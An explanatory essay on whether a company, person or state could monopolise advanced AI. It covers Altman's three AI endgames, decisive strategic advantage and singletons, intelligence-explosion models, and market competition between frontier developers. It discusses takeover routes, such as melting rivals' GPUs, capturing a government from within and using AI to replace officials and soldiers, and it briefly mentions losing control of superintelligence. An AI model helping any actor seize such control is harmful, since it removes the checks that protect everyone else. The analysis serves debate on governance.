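# Could one actor monopolise advanced AI, and what are promises to share it worth?

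## What it would mean to monopolise advanced AI

A person, company or state would monopolise advanced AI if it controlled the most capable systems and could keep everyone else from having anything comparable. As of December 2026, nobody has such a monopoly. At least four American companies sell models near the frontier, and several Chinese companies are not far behind. The people who run these companies still openly discuss the possibility of a monopoly, and several have promised to prevent one by sharing what they build.

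In mid-October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described to his staff three ways the AI race might end. The Information reported this in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, and the business magazine Inc. Russia published a fuller summary. In the first ending, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects AI systems, audits developers and tracks how much computing power and energy they use. OpenAI had proposed such an agency in May 2023. The agency would need the cooperation of every country that builds leading models, including China. In the second, the big laboratories merge or work in a joint organisation, much as European physicists do at CERN, and the joint body supplies models to its member states. Altman called this the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested it about a decade ago.

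In the third ending, one developer builds a self-improving AI and becomes rich enough from it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models. Altman named this ending after Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist. According to Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI*, Yudkowsky had used burning all GPUs as an example of what a responsible actor might need to be able to do to stop a malicious one. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames* (2026) quotes Altman telling his staff, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He reportedly leaned towards the inspectorate, and OpenAI intends to settle on a position within a year.

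Two of these three endings, the merged laboratory and the firm that melts the GPUs, leave the world with a single leading developer, so the number of developers cannot separate an acceptable ending from a terrible one. The difference must lie in who directs that developer, who gets to use its models, and whether anyone outside can still say no to it.

### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company whose best models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Building such models takes a lot of compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training produces the model's weights, a very large file of learned numbers. Anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model, so a developer that wants to keep the model to itself has to guard the file. Most developers sell access without handing the file over. Customers send requests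 to the developer's servers and pay by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

A withheld model is a working model that its developer uses itself or gives only to chosen partners. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave privileged access to firms that run important digital infrastructure, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair their own weaknesses first. A developer can also sell one version of a model and withhold another. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying system at the same price, according to TecAdmin's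 *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme.

Two more common terms have no settled meaning. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to systems that can automate most of the tasks people do. Superintelligence refers to AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field or, on a more demanding definition, all of humanity put together. Both definitions come from Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. People disagree about whether AGI already exists. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is superb at some tasks and poor at others. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2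 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that when the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 and five other models real tasks from its own office work, none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. For the question of monopoly, these labels matter less than what a system lets its owner do that others cannot.

### Who is at the frontier

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026. All of these models are closed, meaning customers can use them but cannot download the weights. Which one is best depends on the measure. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are at the top of Epoch's index of general capability. GPT-6.2 Astra also came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from commercially valuable fields such as chip design, finance and law. However, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues,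 2026) describes it as bad at software engineering.

Ordinary users rank the models differently. On Arena, where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall table for 16 to 22 November, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth, Fable 5.2 was seventh, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd but only 39 points behind the leader on a scale like the one used to rate chess players. With a gap that size, voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. On the separate table for building web pages, Alibaba's new model was ninth. These votes reflect taste more than ability. Every measure here also covers only models on sale, so a developer with a stronger model in-house would be further ahead than its public ranking suggests.

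### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

Google's place on Arena is a good example of a lead without monopoly power. A lead is how far one developer is ahead, in months or in capability, and a rival's next release can erase it. Google could not use its position to dictate prices, because customers could switch to Anthropic or OpenAI the same day. It also could not stop either company from training a better model.

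A firm has a market monopoly when it sells something buyers cannot get elsewhere. It can raise prices, choose its customers and deny competitors what they need. It still has to pay taxes and obey courts, and a government can break it up. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought that a firm that came to dominate the economy through AI would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's. He made this point in the discussion under Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

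Bostrom calls the next condition a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages big enough for complete world domination. Nobody can enforce the law against an actor that has one. Altman's phrase about melting GPUs could describe either a monopoly or a decisive strategic advantage. On the milder reading, which Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* (2026) allows for, the winning firm controls rivals' access to chips. A firm that did this by buying up the supply would have a monopoly, and governments could undo it. On the stronger reading, the firm can switch off hardware that belongs to others, presumably including armies and intelligence services, and only this would be a decisive strategic advantage.

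Christiano estimated in 2014 that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, the equivalent of a ten-trillion-dollar budget. He thought this conceivable but unlikely. A commenter, diegocaleiro, objected that a team need not match the whole economy if it can overpower the world's armed forces. Christiano answered that a thousandfold gain would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Budgets have grown a great deal since then. OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme alone involves investment of 500 billion dollars, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con una sola empresa con todo el poder* (2026). A developer that spent 100 billion dollars a year would need a hundredfold gain to reach Christiano's ten trillion, which is still enormous but much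 smaller than the gain he had in mind.

Very capable AI does not by itself give anyone this kind of advantage. Grace points out that copies of a model could together be worth more than all human labour without giving anyone dominance, if thousands of different organisations control the copies and use them for their own ends. Most technologies have turned out this way. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that AI will be different, and that the first actor to reach superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage. They compare it with two other views. One is that humans will lose control of superintelligence, so whoever builds it first will gain nothing. The other is that AI will replace a great deal of human work without letting anyone overpower everyone else. A monopolist comes to dominate the world only under the dominance doctrine, and only if the builders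 can control what they have built.

The last condition is the singleton, a term that Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed from set theory for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency can fend off any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively controls the main features of its domain, including taxation and who holds territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop would qualify. A moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else could also qualify. Altman's inspectorate would not, because it could veto AI systems but would have no control over taxes or borders.

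A decisive advantage is one route to a singleton, because the holder can use its superiority to stop others from catching up. States could also create a singleton by agreement, with no one having been far ahead, and an actor with the means of domination may not use them. One commenter under Grace's post suggested the United States of 1945 as an example of an unused advantage. It was the only country with atomic bombs, and its main rival, the Soviet Union, was wrecked, but no American world government followed. Another commenter doubted that the advantage was real, because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a great deal of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

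Bostrom thinks a good singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that independent powers cannot solve among themselves, and that some singleton will more likely than not eventually form. He worries that a bad one's errors would go uncorrected. A state that ruins itself today has neighbours that overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to do this, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

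### A person, a company or a state

In a November 2026 interview, Altman said that one of two extremes in which everything goes badly is a person, a company or a country having too much power over the rest. He thought such an arrangement would be unstable, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). The three kinds of actor face different obstacles, but they overlap, because a person can control a company and a company operates within a country.

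To monopolise advanced AI through a company, a person or inner circle would have to keep control of that company. Bostrom's chapter distinguishes the people who work on a project from those who control it, who can be far fewer. Formal authority does not guarantee control. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, some 700 employees threatened to resign, and he was back within days. Such a threat would be less effective if AI systems did most of the work.

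A company is subject to the state it operates in. In June 2026, according to Inc. Russia, the United States government imposed export restrictions on Anthropic over possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and the company temporarily closed access to it. A firm that a government can halt this way may dominate a market, but it has no decisive strategic advantage. A state that took over its leading developer would already have an army and a legal system. But it would face other states, some with nuclear weapons, and Amadori and colleagues add that even a state that won the race might not stay stable at home. A developer's promise that "no single company should control AI" is therefore weaker than it looks if that developer would accept control by a single government.

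### Four things "sharing" can mean

Developers who promise to share advanced AI may mean quite different things. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of "democratising" AI, and the same division works for sharing.

One can share use of advanced AI by letting people run the models cheaply or free. One can share the means of developing it: the weights, the science behind them, or compute for outsiders. One can share the money through taxes, gifts or an arrangement like the Windfall Clause, in which a firm binds itself to give away part of its profits once they pass a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output (more than a trillion dollars a year). One can also share decisions about what to build and release, for instance through legislation or an assembly of citizens who are drawn by lot and hear from experts before they decide.

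Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released on 12 November 2026, shows that a company can give people access to a model without sharing ownership or control. It has a free tier, but Google keeps the weights, and the free tier gives users no share of Google's profits and no vote on what the company trains next. A monopolist could likewise serve every person on earth at no charge and still be the only one able to build the next model or switch off the current one.

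Sharing weights goes further, because it puts a working model in hands that the developer does not control. Access ranges from models that only a few insiders know exist to models that anyone can download in full, with arrangements such as access for approved researchers in between. These intermediate arrangements can be less restrictive than they look. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to academics case by case, and within about a week someone had leaked them to the public. Releasing weights also does not give others a say in whether to release them. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-model company Stability AI, defended open release by arguing that no "centralised, unelected entity" should control such powerful technology. But his own company had decided on the release, and Seger and colleagues observe that he was not addressing who ought to make that choice.

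The four kinds of sharing can also conflict. If the public had a real say in decisions, it might vote to restrict some models, which would reduce access to those models and their weights. Seger and colleagues hold that the public's say should then take precedence, since the other three are good only if the people they affect want them. They give the example of an AI system for discovering drugs, which someone could also use to find poisons. Few people need to run it, so a restricted group could do so while the medicines go to everyone. Their principle leaves open whose vote counts. A model built in California affects people in Lagos and Jakarta, who don't elect the legislatures that might regulate it.

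## How a small lead could grow when AI does the research

A developer does not have a monopoly if a rival's next release can erase its lead. That lead could last longer if AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems. The developer with the best model would then also have the best AI researcher, and could use it to build an even better model.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that it might not, because improvements can become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them.

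### The research feedback loop

A developer can improve its AI by using more compute or by improving its software. Software here means everything except the hardware, namely the training methods, the data, the model's design and the tools around it. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI took over all the software research while the stock of chips stayed the same.

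The loop would start when a developer trains a model that can do the work of its human researchers. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the developer can then use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson think the chips needed to train a frontier model in early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. The copies look for better software, which lets the same chips run more copies, or cleverer ones, to look for the next improvement. The loop could move quickly because no step requires building a chip factory.

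Research could also speed up abruptly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. AI's growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does a tiny share of it, but once AI does about as much as people do, the total starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

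Progress could still slow, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months and progress is slowing. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half and progress is speeding up. The tipping point is four papers, where the work needed has doubled along with the number of AIs, so the next doubling also takes two months.

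### When progress speeds up and when it slows down

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. Let A be the quality of the software, meaning how much useful work a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and let R be research effort. Leaving out a constant that sets the units,

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.25, each doubling of A slows progress by about 16% unless research effort rises.

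When people do the research, R rises only as fast as developers hire. When AI does all of it on fixed compute, R rises in step with A, because software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research. Putting A in place of R turns the right-hand side into A^(λ−β). Progress therefore gets faster as A rises if λ is larger than β, and slower if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the threshold at 1. This ratio is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research ever done on it.

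Eth and Davidson work through both cases, assuming that the first doubling after full automation takes a month and that no work is duplicated. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. The second takes 41 days, the third 55, the fourth 74 and the fifth 100, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months and more slowly after that. Even this slowing feedback loop might roughly match the pace at which frontier AI has been improving with ever more chips.

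With r at 3, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the one before: 19 days, then 12, then 7.6, then 4.8. An endless series of doublings would take only 81 days in total, at which point the equation implies infinitely good software. No real loop could do that, because a fixed stock of chips limits how good software can get. As software approaches that limit, r must fall towards zero, but nobody knows how far away the limit is.

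### What the loop does to a lead

Suppose two developers have equal compute and improve along the same path, but one is six months behind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the leader gets about 2.4 times (√6) as much from its chips as the follower does. If progress then becomes ten times faster and the follower stays six months behind, the gap equals five years of progress at the old rate, and the leader gets 6^5, or about 7,800, times as much from its chips.

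The result depends heavily on the yearly rate. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending partly on whether they cover only the first stage of training or later stages too. The accelerated gap would be 243-fold at a rate of threefold a year and 100,000-fold at a rate of tenfold.

The calculation also assumes that the tenfold pace lasts at least six months and that software has room for a gain of nearly four factors of ten. Above all, it assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, although real followers narrow the gap by copying, hiring and buying. A 7,800-fold gap in efficiency also does not make a model 7,800 times as clever. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that a millionfold gain might give a developer 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.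 Measured in factors of ten, 7,800 is about two-thirds of the way to a million.

Whether the gap lasts depends on r. In the example with r at 0.7, the leader is about 14 times ahead when the follower starts its own loop six months later. The gap then narrows to about fourfold by day 300 and to less than twofold after two years, because progress slows over time and the leader is always further along. With r at 3, the leader could have an enormous lead and be near the limits of its hardware before the follower had begun. The follower would reach that point about six months later, unless the leader had used the time to stop it, so the lead might not last long.

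### Estimates of r and of the speed-up

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson gathered such estimates from Epoch AI, which were 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for new abilities as well as lower costs, Eth and Davidson guessed that r for AI software was between 1 and 4.

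Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, reached a lower figure. They treat compute for experiments as a separate ingredient of research, so their r is λα/β, where α is the weight of researchers' work relative to experiments. They started from 1.4 for image recognition and doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger machines that offer new easy gains, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen as a field matures. They put the range at 0.4 to 3.6. Several of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the tipping point, so the estimate is only weak evidence that the loop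 would accelerate at all.

Their other main estimate is how much software progress would initially speed up when AI replaces the human researchers. They define this moment quite generously, as the point when each researcher is replaced by 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much research labour. Software progress would speed up much less, because the AIs would duplicate work and share the same chips. Surveys of AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10, 21 and 28 times, depending on the question, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

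They then ran simulations with values from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, software improvements alone produced more than three years' worth of AI progress within one year, where a year's worth is the recent annual progress from software and compute combined. In about 20%, they produced more than ten years' worth. The authors call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and ask readers not to trust the exact numbers.

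At their median values, nearly all of this speed comes from the initial jump, and the loop adds little. Each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and r falls below 1 after about eight doublings. A follower that automated its research six months later would get the same jump, so the leader's advantage would depend heavily on what it did in those six months.

Karthik Tadepalli of the research centre GovAI objects to representing all research with one number. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), he notes that the usual equation implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. In this model, an accelerating loop needs both to grow fast enough.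 If the share of tasks grows too slowly, the tasks left to humans delay the research, and if the work per unit of compute grows too slowly, there isn't enough compute for AI to do all the tasks it can.

Tadepalli estimates that the work AI does per unit of compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at frontier developers have grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms gives an r of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimated return on widening the range of tasks is further above 1, at 3.45, though its range also extends below 1. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, but he says this is not the probability of an explosion. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Using the sixfold rate from Ho and colleagues would roughly double his r, but their figure concerns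 the compute needed to train a model, while his argument depends on the compute needed to run one.

### Would a shortage of chips stop the loop?

AI researchers learn what works mostly by training models and comparing them, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold and the stock of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as many chips as before. Past progress might have come more from growing compute than from clever people, in which case estimates of r from that period are too high.

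Eth and Davidson offer several replies to the objection that limited compute would hold back AI research. Better software lets each experiment use less compute, so fixed hardware can run more of them. Developers can also experiment on small models and extrapolate. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. A huge supply of AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. But Eth and Davidson concede that if the best models keep growing, developers may learn little about them from experiments on small ones. AI researchers consulted for the scenario *AI 2027* expected to make progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. That supports Eth and Davidson, though a tenth is a much milder cut than the thousandth in the GPT-4 example.

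If researchers' work can substitute for compute, large numbers of AI researchers could make up for scarce chips. If research needs both together, extra researchers would soon sit idle. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this with data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so AI systems could keep improving AI without more chips. That result could change if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models. The 2026 paper they co-wrote with Cunningham describes these findings as inconclusive.

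Two other critics, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, doubt that the loop would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Training time looks like a smaller obstacle, even though a new model can take months to train. When Davidson and Houlden modelled developers using some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, the share of simulations with three years of progress in one year rose only from 56% to 57%.

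If chips limit the loop, followers will not necessarily benefit. The developer with the most chips could run the most experiments, and a better model brings in revenue that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this commercial loop is already under way at individual firms. It is slower than a loop in software alone because it requires making and powering more chips.

### How much AI speeds up research today

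AI is already speeding up AI research, but probably not yet enough for the feedback loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each one-point rise on Epoch's index of general capability to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been roughly 9% per point since coding agents arrived, based on scattered reports of speed-ups from AI engineers. They also find signs that the gain has been rising.

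Progress in AI has accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years from about April 2024 as in the two years before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, compared with 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. These figures do not show that AI doing research caused the acceleration. It began around the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering and turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and growing compute also contributed. Tadepalli relies on an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in task length and additional compute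 for the rest. Cunningham and colleagues caution that estimates of training compute since 2024 are uncertain, which makes any such split hard to check.

AI companies have better evidence but publish little of it. Tadepalli describes an Anthropic study that divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic released only the totals, so he could not use the data. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's case in February 2026 relied substantially on private evidence, including its own monitoring for signs of acceleration. A rival or a government would have trouble telling from outside that one developer's AI was rapidly speeding up its own development.

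OpenAI has made automated research one of its three main goals. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that by March 2028 AI systems working with human researchers may do "a significant fraction" of the company's research. They expect research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years. These are the company's forecasts about its own work, and "a significant fraction" is well short of the full automation in Davidson and Houlden's model.

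A developer with a self-sustaining loop could still be ahead in only a few fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve AI software from the broad ones that affect the rest of the economy. Optimising code suits AI because a computer can check the result at once. A developer's AI might become far better than its rivals' at optimising code but remain close to them at running a factory or planning a military campaign.

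### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual progress

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress is gradual and spread across many projects. He imagined a world like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that during the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered them. At the faster pace, a lead of about four months to three years should give the same advantage. Technology companies often have leads of that length, so one of them might only have to keep its lead for a few years.

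No country managed this in the nineteenth century. Kokotajlo's explanation was that a country's industrial secrets were spread across its whole economy, and spies had decades to collect them. An AI company can keep its best ideas inside one organisation, and would have to guard them for only a few years.

In January 2021 he withdrew the argument. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Projects that all hoard their discoveries are like identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars, which represents the lead in ideas, grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance grows a little and the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

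If everything speeds up tenfold and the two developers six months apart each rely entirely on their own discoveries, they stay six months apart, but the leader's efficiency advantage grows from 2.4-fold to 7,800-fold. If all the new progress is public, the advantage stays at 2.4-fold and the follower needs only about 18 days to close it. One reader asked whether domination depends on the lead in ideas, regardless of the lead in time, and Kokotajlo allowed that it might. Even then, a 2.4-fold advantage would be no more decisive after the speed-up than before it.

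Kokotajlo still thought that one company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Paul Christiano, who had doubted in 2014 that an AI firm could outgrow the rest of the world, agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was picturing a company gaining control of the American government from within, rather than fighting a war against the United States. The company would do this through lobbying and activism that its technology made far more effective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether even a state that won the race could completely dominate the losers.

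## How a lead could be turned into control

A leader that wanted control would have to use its lead to get it, because having the best model does not by itself stop others from training their own. Even the company Kokotajlo imagined would still have had to gain control of the American government. A leader could take so much of the market that rivals could not pay for their next model. A leading country's economy could outgrow everyone else's. A leader could also threaten rivals or disable their computers. Or a few people at the top could use AI to replace the staff, officials and soldiers whose cooperation they would otherwise need.

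### Taking the market

General-purpose AI models cost a great deal to train and much less to run. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why this favours large firms. A developer pays for the main training run once, pays a smaller sum to adapt the model to each kind of work, and can then serve extra customers cheaply. The firm with the most customers therefore has the lowest training cost per customer. The same model can check code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a firm that sells to many industries spreads the cost further.

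How many developers the market can support depends on how fast the cost of staying at the frontier grows compared with the market. Suppose customers pay developers 100 billion dollars a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend 20 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support five developers. If that cost grows fivefold while the market only doubles, it can support two. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would grow faster.

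They compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many of those markets went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before most firms gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. AI has weaker network effects, because one person's ChatGPT account is hardly more useful when a friend has one too. User data helps a developer improve its models, but it is not the main source of quality. Habit, however, keeps customers from switching. AI also has the research feedback loop, which platforms lacked. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic presents closing this loop as its core business plan in its stock-market prospectus and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails.

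David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argued in 2026 that Anthropic was heading for a historic monopoly. The claim is understandable given the company's growth. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was nearly three times Anthropic's, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI within months. The table takes Anthropic's reported revenue from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its OpenAI figures are from The Information, as given in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, which also gives Anthropic's nine-month total.

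| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | $5.7bn | 45% |
| Second | $11.6bn | $6.7bn | 63% |
| Third | $17.0bn | $10.0bn | 63% |

Anthropic stopped growing faster than OpenAI in the third quarter. Its growth fell to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* reports, while OpenAI grew by 49%. In November Anthropic's revenue was running at 81 billion dollars a year, and the company warned that growth might slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. Michael Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) puts OpenAI's rate at about 70 billion. The gap is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts everything that customers pay for its models through cloud companies as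 revenue, while OpenAI leaves out the cloud companies' share.

How dominant Anthropic looks also depends on which market one measures. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies share 70% of what businesses spent on AI coding tools. Among customers of Ramp, a corporate credit card company, 44.8% pay for Anthropic's models and 40.6% for OpenAI's, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, on the German site Aktiencheck, though these customers are not representative of American business. Among consumers OpenAI is well ahead, with 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT every week. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that even a large share of a well-defined market is not proof of market power, because a firm can win customers by being better.

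Prices are a better test, since a monopolist can raise them without losing many customers. According to Ramp, AI prices fell by about 21% in six weeks this autumn. OpenAI offered discounts to undercut Anthropic, and its sales to businesses doubled in a quarter. About 1% of companies account for 80% of the two developers' revenue in Ramp's data, so losing a few large customers could badly hurt either developer. Hindustan Times reports that many of the heaviest users have begun switching to cheaper models. Sacks himself conceded in August that a technical setback could quickly turn Anthropic's products into commodities, according to a podcast summary by Shortform (2026). Anthropic has a strong lead in one valuable market, but it can't yet keep competitors out.

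Falling prices could still end in a monopoly, as they did for some platforms, if most developers run out of money. Anthropic has committed to spending 895 billion dollars, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, which is about 17 times its expected revenue for 2026. Few start-ups could match that. But Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it competes for compute with much richer companies, many of which own data centres and design their own chips. Google can pay for new models with its advertising revenue, so it doesn't have to win the AI market to stay in it. Anthropic is not yet paying for its expansion out of profits, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it went back to an operating loss. Its stock-market listing in November raised 81 billion dollars, so for now its lead helps it buy compute mainly by attracting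 investors.

Frontier training may not stay this expensive, either. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, points out that OpenAI used less compute in the first stage of training for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and got a better model by using more in later stages. He concludes that huge training runs give no lasting protection from competitors. The size of Anthropic's commitments suggests that its managers disagree, though they may expect to need the chips to serve customers.

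A leader could also shut out rivals by controlling something they need. When OpenAI raised money in October 2024, it asked investors, including the chipmaker Nvidia, not to fund its rivals. Korinek and Vipra saw a similar danger from suppliers. Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, was developing competing models and could have used its position to strangle OpenAI. Most of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, mainly by TSMC, so a developer that bought up most of TSMC's output could leave its competitors short of chips. But it would have to outbid Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and TSMC would have good reason not to depend on a single customer. Competition authorities would probably step in as well. In July 2024, American, British and European regulators issued a joint statement that named control over key inputs as a concern.

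### Outgrowing everyone else

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that a country might come to dominate the world without attacking anyone if its economy grew much faster than all the others. In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow at 3% a year, the ratio between their economies stays the same. AI and robots that could do all human work might change this, because a country could spend its output on making more of them, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect such an acceleration.

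In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy. Output after t years is then

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the speed. Take two countries that neither trade with nor copy each other, with outputs of 60 and 40. Choose k so that the larger starts out growing at 6% a year and the smaller at 4%. After ten years their outputs are 150 and 67, and the larger country's share of the total has risen from 60% to 69%. After 15 years they are 600 and 100, a share of 86%. One year later they are 1,500 and 111, a share of 93%. The larger economy becomes infinite before the end of the 17th year, which is impossible, so the formula can only describe growth until something else limits it.

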